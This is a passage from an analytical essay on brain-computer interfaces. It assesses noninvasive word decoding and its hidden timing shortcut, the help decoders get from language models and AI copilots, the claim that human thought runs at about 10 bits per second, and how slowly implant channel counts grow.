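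If every target were a letter, a selection every 0.7 seconds would produce about 17 words per minute, almost as fast as BrainGate's handwriting implant. Writing freely would probably be slower. Renton, Mattingley and Painter (2019) noted in *Optimising non-invasive brain-computer interface systems for free communication between naïve human participants* that the best typing rates of the time, about 10 words per minute, typically came from experienced users repeatedly typing a single phrase. These users did not have to decide what to say while searching a flickering keyboard for the letters.

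### Decoding words people hear

Reading words directly from the brain would avoid the flickering keyboard. Most noninvasive research on decoding words uses recordings of people listening to stories or watching films. Jayalath and colleagues scored several of these systems with open-vocabulary mutual information, their measure of how much of everyday speech a system can convey. The best decoders they tested on three sets of MEG recordings conveyed 0.3%, 1.8% and 2.4%, and an fMRI system built by Jerry Tang and colleagues conveyed 3.6%. The best speech implant scored 93.7%. The noninvasive systems scored low mainly because they identified words much less reliably than the implants did, even though most of them covered more of everyday speech than the 50-word implants.

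Even 2.4% is probably too high. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) found that the decoder behind the 1.8% and 2.4% figures can do well without using brain activity. The decoder, developed by d'Ascoli and colleagues, takes a three-second clip of the recording from the start of each word and analyses all the clips from a sentence together. Words come much faster than one every three seconds, so neighbouring clips overlap. The software can line up the shared parts to work out how long each word lasted. Duration alone narrows down the choice of word, since "the" is usually much shorter than "something".

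To test this, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the MEG recordings with artificial signals unrelated to the brain. The table shows how often the decoder picked the right word out of 50, averaged so that each word counted equally.

| Signal | Decoder could use the overlap | Decoder could not use the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Real MEG | 22.3% | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal | 22.0% | 5.8% |

Given only the time between words, the model scored 22.9%, slightly better than with real brain recordings. By Wolpaw's formula, 22.3% accuracy on 50 words gives 0.52 bits per word and 9.5% gives 0.11, so about four fifths of the apparent information disappears when the overlap is removed. At average talking speed, 0.11 bits per word is about 0.3 bits per second.

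Removing the shortcut also led to a better system, because combining the decoder's predictions became useful once they were based on brain activity. Jayalath and Parker Jones averaged the predictions over five recordings of each word and used a language model to pick out plausible sentences. On 100 sentences that patients might need, the system got 36.6% of words wrong, compared with 65.6% when it had only one recording of each word. But the vocabulary was only 92 words, and the system was told how many words each sentence had and when each word began. If users had to produce every word five times, they would also communicate at a fifth of the speed.

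Decoding heard speech doesn't let people communicate, because the words come from a loudspeaker, as they did for the sheep in Paradromics' experiment. Researchers study listening because it produces relatively strong signals and because they know exactly when each word occurred. They don't have that timing when someone wants to say something. Mantegna and colleagues acknowledge that BCI users will have to attempt or imagine speech, and they are collecting recordings of inner speech. *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026), an early attempt to decode imagined speech, translates brain activity from imagined words into the activity expected from hearing them. The method beat chance for every person left out of its training, in a test on the 20 words that were easiest to decode.

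### Decoding words people type

Meta's Brain2Qwerty comes closer to communication because people produce the text themselves. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes the first version, which was tested on 35 healthy volunteers as they typed sentences they had briefly memorised. The system got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. It also needed the exact timing of every keystroke.

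The second version receives no information about when each word or keystroke occurs, so the timing shortcut cannot explain its results. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The system got an average of 39% of words wrong, and 22% for the best participant. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the system's 61% word accuracy with 8% for other noninvasive methods. BrainGate's typing implant, however, got only 1.6% of words wrong.

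The volunteers were physically moving their fingers. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) calls this the catch, because the people the system is meant for cannot type. They would have to attempt the movements, and the decoder might not work as well on those signals. Healthy people have no use for the system as it stands, because the keyboard records the same sentence almost perfectly.

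Meta describes its non-invasive brain-to-text system as capable of decoding in real time, but it does not yet do so, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The researchers hope to switch to portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature. They found that half the sensors performed nearly as well as the full set, which should make a smaller device easier to build.

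### What language models and copilots add

Brain2Qwerty also shows how much of a decoder's accuracy can come from a language model. The Decoder compares the second version with two simpler ones. One reads characters from the brain signal without a language model, and the other corrects those characters with an N-gram model, which is based on how common different letter sequences are.

| Version | Words wrong | Characters wrong |
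|---|---|---|
| No language model | 55% | 28% |
| N-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Large language model trained on brain signals | 39% | 31% |

The N-gram model accounts for 12 of the 16 percentage points by which word errors fell, and its only input is the first decoder's output, not the brain recording. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, which is a basic result in information theory. Like the language models in speech implants, the N-gram model only fills in what people were likely to be saying. The large language model may do slightly more, because its training on brain signals could help it recover information that the first decoder discarded.

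It also makes mistakes that read as fluent text. When one volunteer typed "cars are not allowed on this road", the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". A reader can't tell from such a sentence that something went wrong, which would be dangerous if the reader were an AI waiting for instructions. The N-gram model leaves more errors that are easy to recognize.

Scores for generated text can hide the same problem. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, describes NeuSpeech, an MEG system that scored 60.3 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap. But the test could include sentences from its training data. Another system, NeuGPT, improved on word overlap while getting 99.8% of characters wrong. Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones wrote in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) that earlier noninvasive systems had not beaten chance on standard measures,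 and they presented the first that clearly did.

AI can also help with movement. Jonathan Kao and colleagues at UCLA paired an EEG decoder with AI "copilots" that helped users steer a cursor or a robotic arm (*Brain–Computer Interface Control With Artificial Intelligence Copilots*, 2025). With a copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor 3.9 times as well as without one. The participant could also use the arm to pick up blocks and put them in specified places, but only with the copilot.

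This improvement lets the user do things they couldn't do before, but it doesn't mean that the EEG carried 3.9 times as much information. Choosing one of four blocks and one of four places takes only four bits. Guiding an arm to a block, closing the hand and setting the block down takes a long series of small corrections, but the copilot can supply most of them once it has identified the goal.

If there were only one block and one place to put it, a good enough copilot could finish the task with the EEG cap switched off. Researchers can find out how much the user contributes by running the copilot on a meaningless signal, as Jayalath and Parker Jones did with their decoder, and seeing how far performance falls.

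### Whether more data would close the gap

Optimists expect larger sets of recordings to make up for weak signals. Zhang and colleagues report that Brain2Qwerty's accuracy improves "log-linearly" with the amount of data, and Conduit makes a similar claim for its thought-to-text models. A log-linear trend has the form

score = a + b × log₁₀(hours of recordings)

where *a* is the starting level and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in data. The gains keep coming, but each one costs ten times as much data as the last. Suppose that every tenfold increase cut Brain2Qwerty's word error rate by ten percentage points. Going from 39% to 9% would then take 1,000 times as many recordings, or 10,000 hours per person, which is about five years of full-time work. The ten points are invented, and data from other people might replace much of this, but a straight line on a logarithmic chart can still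 lead to an impractical amount of recording.

Conduit's claim is hard to assess. Bashkansky says that the score of the company's models rises in a straight line with the logarithm of hours recorded, and compares their current stage to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But she gives no figures for the slope or the current level and is deliberately vague about the hardware. The score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the model's numerical representation of a text matches that of the text the person wrote. The score cannot exceed 1, so the line must eventually flatten, and it cannot be converted directly into words or bits per second. Tom's Hardware reports that Conduit took six months to collect about 10,000 hours. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take another four and a half years.

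Conduit's recordings come from thousands of people, so they average no more than a few hours each. But according to Mantegna and colleagues, hours per person improve decoding more than total hours do. This is why about 80 of the 104 hours in LibriBrain100 come from a single volunteer, who listened to every Sherlock Holmes book. Collecting that much from every user would be impractical, so Mantegna and colleagues also tested whether one person's data could help others. Adding the first volunteer's recordings to the training data raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points for 32 other people, and ten minutes of recordings from a new person worked almost as well as 40.

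Some of the gain may have come from the timing of the words, which is the same for everyone who listens to an audiobook and so could transfer from one person to another. The model could have used this timing because it analysed overlapping clips together, as the one with the timing shortcut did. The result would be very good news for Conduit's approach if the gain came entirely from brain activity.

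Better software has produced large gains on the same recordings. In *MEG2text*, Yang and Duan (2026) tested how often a decoder's ten best guesses from a list of 50 words included the right one. They raised that rate from 47.2% to 64.1%, compared with 20% by chance. About seven points of the gain came from fixing two faults in the published code, one of which had left a training setting on during testing. The decoder's first guess was still right only about 12% of the time. Their system also uses overlapping clips, so some of its accuracy may come from timing too.

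More training data helps a decoder learn what to look for, but it does not make a new recording clearer. When Jayalath and Parker Jones gave their system five recordings of each word instead of one, word errors fell by nearly half, which shows how much noise there is in a single recording. Even a decoder trained on unlimited data would have to interpret a new thought from one noisy recording. Nobody knows how high a limit this noise sets. Bashkansky accepts that there is one, but says that for most of the recording methods Conduit uses, its models are not yet close.

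Better sensors would raise the information rate, and several companies, including Merge Labs and Bridge Neurotech, are pursuing ultrasound. Bridge Neurotech emerged in October 2026 with plans for a wearable device that measures the brain's blood flow through the skull. Its founder, Will Biederman, previously led work on the first miniature functional ultrasound device for imaging the human brain. Constantin (2026), in *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*, reports that the company is still enrolling volunteers for its first human study, which will measure their brain activity during simple tasks. It therefore has no information rate to compare with those of EEG and MEG. The study is open to healthy adults and to people who have had part of the skull replaced with certain synthetic implants. Some of these materials let ultrasound through more easily than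 bone does, so comparing the two groups could show how much of the signal the skull blocks.

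## Whether the interface or the brain sets the limit

A better sensor makes people communicate faster only if they can think faster than they talk or type. Musk assumes they can, but the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that thinking is about as slow as talking or typing. If so, even a perfect BCI would do little to speed up a healthy person.

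### How to measure the speed of thought

Zheng and Meister start with a task, estimate how many different things a person could do in a given time, and convert that number into bits. They count only differences that matter to the task. In typing, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key a millisecond later is just noise.

By this method, an advanced typist produces about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers might explain the figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 of them studying the cube. A cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, and he had to work out which one he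 was holding:

log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹) ÷ 5.5 = 65 ÷ 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second

His fingers had little to do during those seconds, so they can't explain the low rate. He also took nearly as long to study the cube as to solve it, which would be surprising if his hands were the main limit.

Memory could be the limit instead, since he had to remember what he saw. Zheng and Meister checked this with a contest in which people memorise the order of a shuffled deck and cannot begin to recall it until five minutes after they first see it. The 2018 record holder studied the cards for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. Remembering for minutes instead of seconds did not lower the rate.

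Laboratory experiments from the early 1950s gave similar results. People pressed the key that matched a lit lamp, and each doubling of the number of lamps delayed them by about the same amount, so they took in about 5 bits of information per second however many lamps there were.

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
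| Matching keys to lamps | Extra delay as lamps are added | About 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, 1 bit each | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | Information per syllable times syllables per second | 39 |
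| Recognising drawings at a glance | About two objects out of 1,000 in half a second | 30 to 50 |

The rates in the table vary tenfold, so "10 bits per second" is a rough figure. Zheng and Meister think many of their estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction. They give 7 bits per second for expert Tetris players, but the inputs they list (36 possible placements and three to four pieces a second) work out to 16 to 21, more than twice as much. The figure of 39 for speech, which is close to the 40 that Paradromics uses, includes much of the redundancy of language. Zheng and Meister get 13 for comfortable narration when they count one bit per character, as they do for typing.

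These uncertainties matter little for Musk's hopes, because even 50 bits per second is far below the thousands, or perhaps a million, that he wants from Neuralink.

### Why a telephone might do as well

Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times the rate at which a person uses information to decide what to do. Zheng and Meister call the fast systems for sensing and moving the "outer brain". The "inner brain" is their term for the slow part that combines goals, memories and a little selected input into decisions.

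Zheng and Meister think Musk's argument feels right because people could have any of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and so feel as if they could have them all at once, although in practice thoughts come one after another. They call this "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and say that he could just use a telephone. They also recommend speech for most paralysed people, who could dictate text and direct a robot with a few spoken words.

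But this is a prediction, and nobody knows what causes the limit it relies on. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says psychologists often blame competition for a limited resource in the brain but are "almost comically unspecific" about what it is. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely, because a realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 of them, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex.

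The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in the work, suggests in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. Zador does not rule out a way around it. If the brain has enough neurons to think about many things at once but its organisation prevents it, a future technology might change that organisation, though a faster connection to a computer would not do so by itself.

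### What the estimate leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and J. A. Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* called "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites the reply as an example of the resistance that Zheng and Meister expected.

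Sauerbrei's is a good objection to claims about how much information the whole brain handles. It supports Musk's argument less, because the signals that keep someone upright are no use for telling an AI what to do.

Paradromics has a commercial reason to dispute the estimate, because it sells its implant on a high data rate. Its founder replied in detail in an essay. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, considers 14 major joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. Describing the body's posture would then take

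14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second

This treats every joint position as equally likely, regardless of where the joint was a tenth of a second ago or what the other joints are doing. But a knee that is half bent now will probably still be about half bent a tenth of a second later. Treating all keys as equally likely would similarly raise the figure for typing from 10 bits per second to 49. The true figure for posture must be far below 465, though it could still be well above 10.

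Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* gives the example of a pianist who reads music, interprets it, listens to the result and works the pedals all at once. It claims that this far exceeds 10 bits per second but offers no calculation. Practice probably lets the pianist decide on a whole phrase rather than on each finger's movement, so the number of decisions could be small even though the movements are complicated.

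Angle is more persuasive about why BCIs need high-resolution recordings. A decoder may need rich recordings of the brain to work out even a very simple intention, just as a speed camera needs more than eight pixels to read the few characters on a number plate. He also points out that people want more from an implant than a completed task. Someone who is paralysed may want to feel that they are moving their own arm rather than tell a robot to do the task.

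Neither point shows that healthy people have more to communicate. Angle himself thinks extra sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster. He also says that if Zheng and Meister are right, a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do.

Other experiments raise doubts about whether the rate is fixed. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a visual target. They assumed that the brain can handle the predictable part of the movement with almost no processing, and measured how much information people used to correct for surprises. This amount rose as the task became harder. People may therefore process only as much as a task makes worthwhile, so measurements from an easy task could underestimate what they can do. This would explain record holders' results less well, since they are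 presumably trying as hard as they can.

The limit can also be lower than 10 bits per second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how unpredictable their stimuli were and how long people saw them. They estimated that cognitive control, the process of selecting which information to deal with, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second.

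The most important objection for Musk's case is that all these methods measure thought through behaviour. Someone might have a fast inner stream of images and half-formed ideas that never reaches their hands or voice. Zheng and Meister try to address this with the game Twenty Questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can identify one item among about a million, so a player who thinks of something in a few seconds has selected about 20 bits in that time, or less than 10 bits per second. But this measures how fast the player settles on one thing, not how much else passed through their mind. Jiang accepts that the size of any hidden stream "remains an empirical question".

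The woman in the Shanghai trial was faster when she recited words silently, which is a small hint that silent language can run faster than attempted speech. But ALS had damaged her speech, and even her silent rate was well below normal talking speed. Her result shows that an implant can bypass a damaged body, but it doesn't show that healthy people can produce language in their heads much faster than they can speak.

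### Why more electrodes may not mean more expression

Jiang doubts that there is such a stream, at least one that runs orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. In his account, 10 bits per second is enough to run a complicated life because people make fairly few high-level choices and leave the details to the rest of the system. A person solving a Rubik's cube, for example, may choose a turn only a few times a second, while their spinal cord, practised movements, sense of touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Similarly, a short sentence can call up a great deal that the speaker and listener already share.

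Jiang also offers an argument from evolution. Mammals' brains differ in volume by several thousandfold, yet their main rhythms run at similar frequencies. He adopts the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles may determine these frequencies, since the proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals. A brain that evolved to control muscles may have no use for intentions that come hundreds of times faster than they can act. The argument is plausible but indirect, because the frequency of a brain rhythm does not measure how many thoughts a person has.

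Jiang argues that the three kinds of bandwidth he distinguishes would grow at different rates. Adding electrodes increases the hardware's capacity. The amount of brain activity that software can tell apart also rises, but more slowly, because neighbouring electrodes pick up overlapping signals and some noise. What a person can express rises more slowly still, because the person has to form an intention, recognise the decoded version as their own and authorise it, and extra electrodes don't speed up any of these steps. Jiang therefore expects large early gains for people with physical impairments, followed by steeply diminishing returns. Paradromics' sheep are an extreme case, since their implants picked up a great deal of information but the sheep expressed nothing.

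Reading speed gives a rough idea of how much confirmation could slow a user down. Suppose a perfect decoder instantly drafts the 100 words someone wants to send. Saying them aloud would take about 38 seconds, while checking the draft would take 11 to 18 seconds at the reading speeds Zheng and Meister use. The user would be two to three times as fast as a speaker, which is a useful gain, but better hardware could not increase that speed further. People could go faster by checking less, as Bashkansky does in her imagined future, but then the AI would make some of their decisions for them.

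Jiang's last level is partly a rule about what should count as a person's own statement, so it isn't purely a limit of the brain. An AI could learn a great deal from signals the person hasn't confirmed. Jiang suggests that a better BCI might detect attention, fatigue, emotion, and actions a person prepares and then cancels. The limit of 10 bits per second on deliberate behaviour does not cap how much of this a device could record. Zheng and Meister's argument is therefore a weaker objection to using brain recordings as training data than to making people communicate faster.

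### Getting information in

People read much faster than they type or talk. The eye rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and takes in seven to nine letters, which gives the 28 to 45 characters a second in the table, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. Skimming can raise this to about 700 words a minute, but readers understand less. The typical language model in e184 produces 100 tokens a second, or 400 characters at about four characters per token, which is nine to fourteen times as fast as a person reads.

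A BCI that sent text to the visual cortex would be unlikely to close this gap. The optic nerve can already carry up to about 100 million bits per second, so the delay in reading comes later, as the brain works out what the words mean. Words sent through electrodes would face the same delay. A device might avoid it by delivering the meaning directly to a later stage of processing, but engineers would first have to solve Bostrom's problem of how that particular brain represents meaning. Angle thinks there may be stages where a little data could produce a rich experience, though he presents this as a direction for research.

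Better displays might help more than neurotechnology, and sooner. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for analysing work between people and AI agents, puts the limit on what people can tell an agent at around 20 bits per second, about the speed of speech. It sees far more room for improvement in what agents can tell people, because an agent can use a diagram or dashboard instead of prose. It says that a good one conveys "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than a written summary. The screen may show that much more information, but it is doubtful that the viewer takes it all in. A good chart helps mainly by letting the viewer find the few bits that matter without reading the rest.

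Attention is a further limit when information comes from several sources. *Artificial Stupidity* describes three bottlenecks. Because of the attentional blink, people often fail to consciously perceive the second of two things that appear in quick succession. Visual short-term memory limits how much of a scene they can hold in mind. The psychological refractory period delays their response to the second of two competing tasks until the brain has dealt with the first. Zheng and Meister note that people at a party follow one conversation at a time and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, though neither task requires movement. Someone who received ten AI agents' reports through ten separate implants would presumably still have to attend to them in turn.

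Musk's supporters sometimes hope to skip this process by loading knowledge or skills into the brain like files. The hard part is making the right changes to the right connections, not finding storage space. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain can store up to about 50 terabytes, based on roughly 100 trillion connections at about 5 bits each. A person who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

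Jiang gives a good reason to think that copying physical skills from one brain to another would fail. A pattern of activity from a pianist's cortex suits that pianist's hands, muscles, sense of touch and way of correcting mistakes, so someone with different hands would need a different pattern. A cyclist learns to balance by wobbling, feeling the wobble and correcting it until brain, body and bicycle work together. Stimulation might speed up this learning by giving clearer feedback or making the brain more ready to change, but the learner would still have to practise.

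Jiang deliberately leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas into the brain. Such knowledge matters more for keeping pace with AI than piano skill does, and it doesn't depend on the shape of a person's hands. But Bostrom's problem applies here too, and someone with a theorem in memory who didn't know when to use it would be little better off than someone who could look it up.

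### An experiment that could settle it

If a healthy person could communicate faster through a BCI than by speaking, typing or any other natural means, that would show that their body had been limiting how fast they could communicate. The person needs to be healthy because a BCI can easily be faster than a damaged voice or hand.

The test would also have to score the BCI and its alternatives the same way. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* did this for a noninvasive BCI and a mouse. The mouse averaged between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second depending on the task, and the BCI never averaged more than 0.5. Typical mouse users score 8 to 10 on Neuralink's grid, so comparing a BCI's score on one test with a mouse's score on another could make the wrong device look faster.

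However, pointing at targets chosen by a computer reveals little about thought. In a better task, the person would describe unfamiliar pictures, in any way they like, until a partner could pick each one out from thousands of similar ones. The score would be the number of bits the partner gained divided by the total time, including time spent deciding what to say and checking the output. Both methods should get the same help from a language model. Researchers should also repeat the test with a meaningless signal, as Jayalath and Parker Jones did.

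Researchers could then switch off some of the electrodes and gradually switch them back on. If the rate kept rising as they did so, the interface would still be the limit. If it levelled off while accuracy stayed high, the limit would probably be in the person, or in the kind of brain activity the device was reading.

That last possibility is a serious complication, because the fastest current implants decode attempted movements. Users attempt speech at roughly the pace of speech, so even a perfect decoder of those attempts could not reveal a faster stream of thought. The experiment needs a device that reliably detects what people mean before they start to put it into words, and no one has built one.

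An interface that let people communicate twice as fast as speech would not settle the question. That gain would fall within the uncertainty of Zheng and Meister's estimates, and users might achieve it by confirming decoded drafts, without the interface tapping any hidden stream of information in the brain. A tenfold gain on unpredictable messages would be very hard to reconcile with their estimates.

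Healthy people do not yet have implants, but some implant users can still speak, including BrainGate's fastest typist, so researchers could begin with them.

Input would need its own test. One group would read an unfamiliar text while another received the same content by stimulation, and the second group's learning time would include calibrating the device. Both groups would then answer questions that required them to combine the new material with what they already knew.

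## How fast interfaces improve, and how much time there is

Testing the limits of thought would require a much better device than anyone has built. Whether such a device could arrive in time to matter depends on how fast interfaces improve compared with AI. By most measures, the capacity of brain-recording hardware takes years to double, while that of AI takes months.

### Neurons recorded at once

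The longest record of progress comes mostly from animal research. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed decades of experiments and found that the number of neurons recorded at the same time had doubled about every seven years. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) compares this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* updates the count, which begins around 1950, when researchers started recording with several electrodes at once.

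Later estimates of the doubling time are a little shorter. Stevenson and Kording originally put it at 7.4 years, which Stevenson has since revised to six, and Mineault and colleagues calculate 5.2 years for electrode recordings made after 1990. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) asks whether progress itself is speeding up, as it has in computing. It may be, but some of the difference between the estimates could come from their different starting dates. Much of the recent growth also comes from one family of research probes, Neuropixels, which produced nine of the ten largest electrode recordings that Mineault and colleagues found.

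Imaging has improved much faster, with a doubling time of 1.6 years, but that rate tells us little about implants for people. In calcium imaging, researchers make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) notes that this has captured the activity of whole brains in small, transparent animals such as young zebrafish. Human brains are large and opaque, and their neurons do not glow unless someone alters them. Filming is also slower than recording with electrodes. According to *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), electrodes could then follow about 250 neurons with a precision of less than a millisecond, while a microscope could cover about 100,000 but took 1.25 seconds to do so.

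Counting neurons can also exaggerate progress. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) warns that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied. The trend reported by Mineault and colleagues also does not account for how clear the signals are. They add that software predicts brain activity log-linearly better with more channels, much as Brain2Qwerty's accuracy improves with more hours of recordings, so each doubling of the hardware may bring only a modest gain.

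### What users can do with them

The best cursor score rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to about 10 in 2026, which gives a doubling time of

9 years ÷ log₂(10 ÷ 3.7) = 6.3 years

This is close to the figure for neurons, but probably by coincidence. Two points cannot show a trend, and these come from different people doing different versions of the grid task. Pandarinath and colleagues mainly used a 36-cell grid, on which each net correct selection counted for 5.1 bits, so 3.7 bits per second meant 0.72 selections per second. On a 900-cell grid, 10 bits per second means 1.02 selections per second. Users were therefore selecting targets only about 40% faster than nine years earlier, although the targets were much smaller. Another doubling would take them far beyond what a healthy person does with a mouse, and nobody knows whether people can pick out targets that fast.

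Speech decoding has improved in accuracy more than in speed. Neuralink's system from 2026 is about as fast as the best 2023 system but gets far fewer words wrong, which makes it much more useful.

Musk hopes for much faster progress. In 2024 he suggested that interfaces could go from 10 bits per second to a million within five years, which would take about 17 doublings, or one every 3.6 months. Two years later, Neuralink's cursor record is only just above 10 bits per second.

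### Channels planned and delivered

Companies also plan to add channels much faster than the historical trend. In 2019 Neuralink described a system with 3,072 electrodes, tested in rats. The implant Arbaugh received in 2024 had 1,024. In June 2025 the company announced plans to reach 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028, which would mean doubling about every eight months. But the large trial that US regulators cleared in November 2026 uses the N1, the model Neuralink's first participants received.

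The number of electrodes implanted in a single person has grown more slowly. The first participant in the BrainGate trials received 96 in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024. That is 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one every 5.9 years. This estimate again rests on two devices, but unlike the cursor scores, it compares the same quantity both times.

A simple extrapolation shows how much depends on the doubling time. Benson-Tilsen's guess for linking distant brain areas was more than a million connections, and a full merge might need many more. Even 100 million channels would be only about one for every 860 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Starting from 1,000 channels,

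years needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ 1,000)

A million channels is about 10 doublings away, and 100 million is about 17.

| Pace | Doubling time (years) | Years to 1 million channels | Years to 100 million channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording's estimate | 7.4 | 74 | 123 |
| Stevenson's update | 6 | 60 | 100 |
| Electrode recordings since 1990 | 5.2 | 52 | 86 |
| Imaging | 1.6 | 16 | 27 |
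| One doubling a year | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Neuralink's 2025 plan | 0.65 | 6 | 11 |

If progress accelerated, the table's slower rows would be too pessimistic. If the next doubling took six years and each one after that took 10% less time than the last, seventeen doublings would take 50 years instead of about 100. A new method could also break the trend, as Merge Labs hopes to do with ultrasound. The table is still useful for judging promises. For example, a company that expects 100 million channels within a decade or so is predicting growth about ten times as fast as the electrode record supports.

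### Why channels are hard to add

Chips are probably the easiest part of an interface to improve. According to *Trend Investigation of Biopotential Recording Front-End Channels for Invasive and Non-Invasive Applications* (2023), no recording chip had more than 20 channels before 2000, and some now have tens of thousands. But a device may use only some of its chip's channels at once. One version of the Neuropixels probe, for example, has 5,120 recording sites but reads from 384 at a time.

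The electrodes also have to be inserted into the brain. Neuralink's implant spreads its 1,024 electrodes over 64 threads, or 16 per thread. At that density, 100 million channels would require more than six million threads. A robot that inserted one every second would need 72 days of continuous surgery. Each thread pushes tissue aside and may damage small blood vessels, and the brain responds by forming scar tissue that can weaken the signal. Thinner threads with more electrodes would help, but they are harder to insert and easier to break.

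Heat is another constraint, because warming the brain by more than a degree or two can harm it. If each channel used five millionths of a watt, 1,000 channels would use five thousandths of a watt, which is manageable. A hundred million channels would use 500 watts, compared with about 20 watts for the whole brain.

The implant would also have to send its data out of the skull. At 30,000 readings a second per channel, as in Singer-Clark and colleagues' system, and 10 bits per reading, 100 million channels would produce 30 trillion bits per second. Reporting only whether each channel had detected a spike in the past millisecond would cut that to 100 billion, but a Bluetooth link like the one Neuralink uses carries a few million at most. A cable through the skin could carry more but would increase the risk of infection. Processing the data inside the skull would reduce what the implant has to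 send but would produce more heat.

Finally, the hardware has to last. Within weeks of Arbaugh's operation, most of his implant's threads had slipped out of place, and Neuralink recovered the lost performance by improving its software. More encouragingly, Harrell used his implant at home for nearly two years, and Paradromics (2026) reports more than four years of stable recordings from electrodes like those in its implant, though in only two sheep.

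Synchron's simpler device has run into the same problem. Surgeons thread the implant, called the Stentrode, through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain, so they don't have to open the skull. Ten people received the first version, and one has used it for more than five years. But on 12 November 2026 Synchron paused enrollment in a trial of the second version because of problems with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to electronics elsewhere in the body. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports that the company had found no safety hazard and that regulators had not ordered the pause. Huxiu also points out that better AI cannot easily make up for electrodes that record through the wall of a blood vessel and can be placed only where there are vessels.

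Five years is a good lifetime for a device that gives a paralysed person a way to communicate. At that rate, a healthy 25-year-old who wanted an implant until age 75 would need ten, and each replacement would involve brain surgery. They might want a new one even sooner if the technology kept improving, since an implant with a tenth of the latest model's channels would be of little use for keeping pace with AI.

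### From patients to healthy users

Neuralink is further along than its US competitors, but it has been slower than Musk expected. According to Virgin Radio Dubai's *musks brain implant company given human study approval*, he predicted at least four times from 2019 that human trials would soon begin. The company did not apply until early 2022, and the FDA turned it down, partly over concerns about the battery. The FDA gave its approval in May 2023, eight months before Arbaugh's operation.

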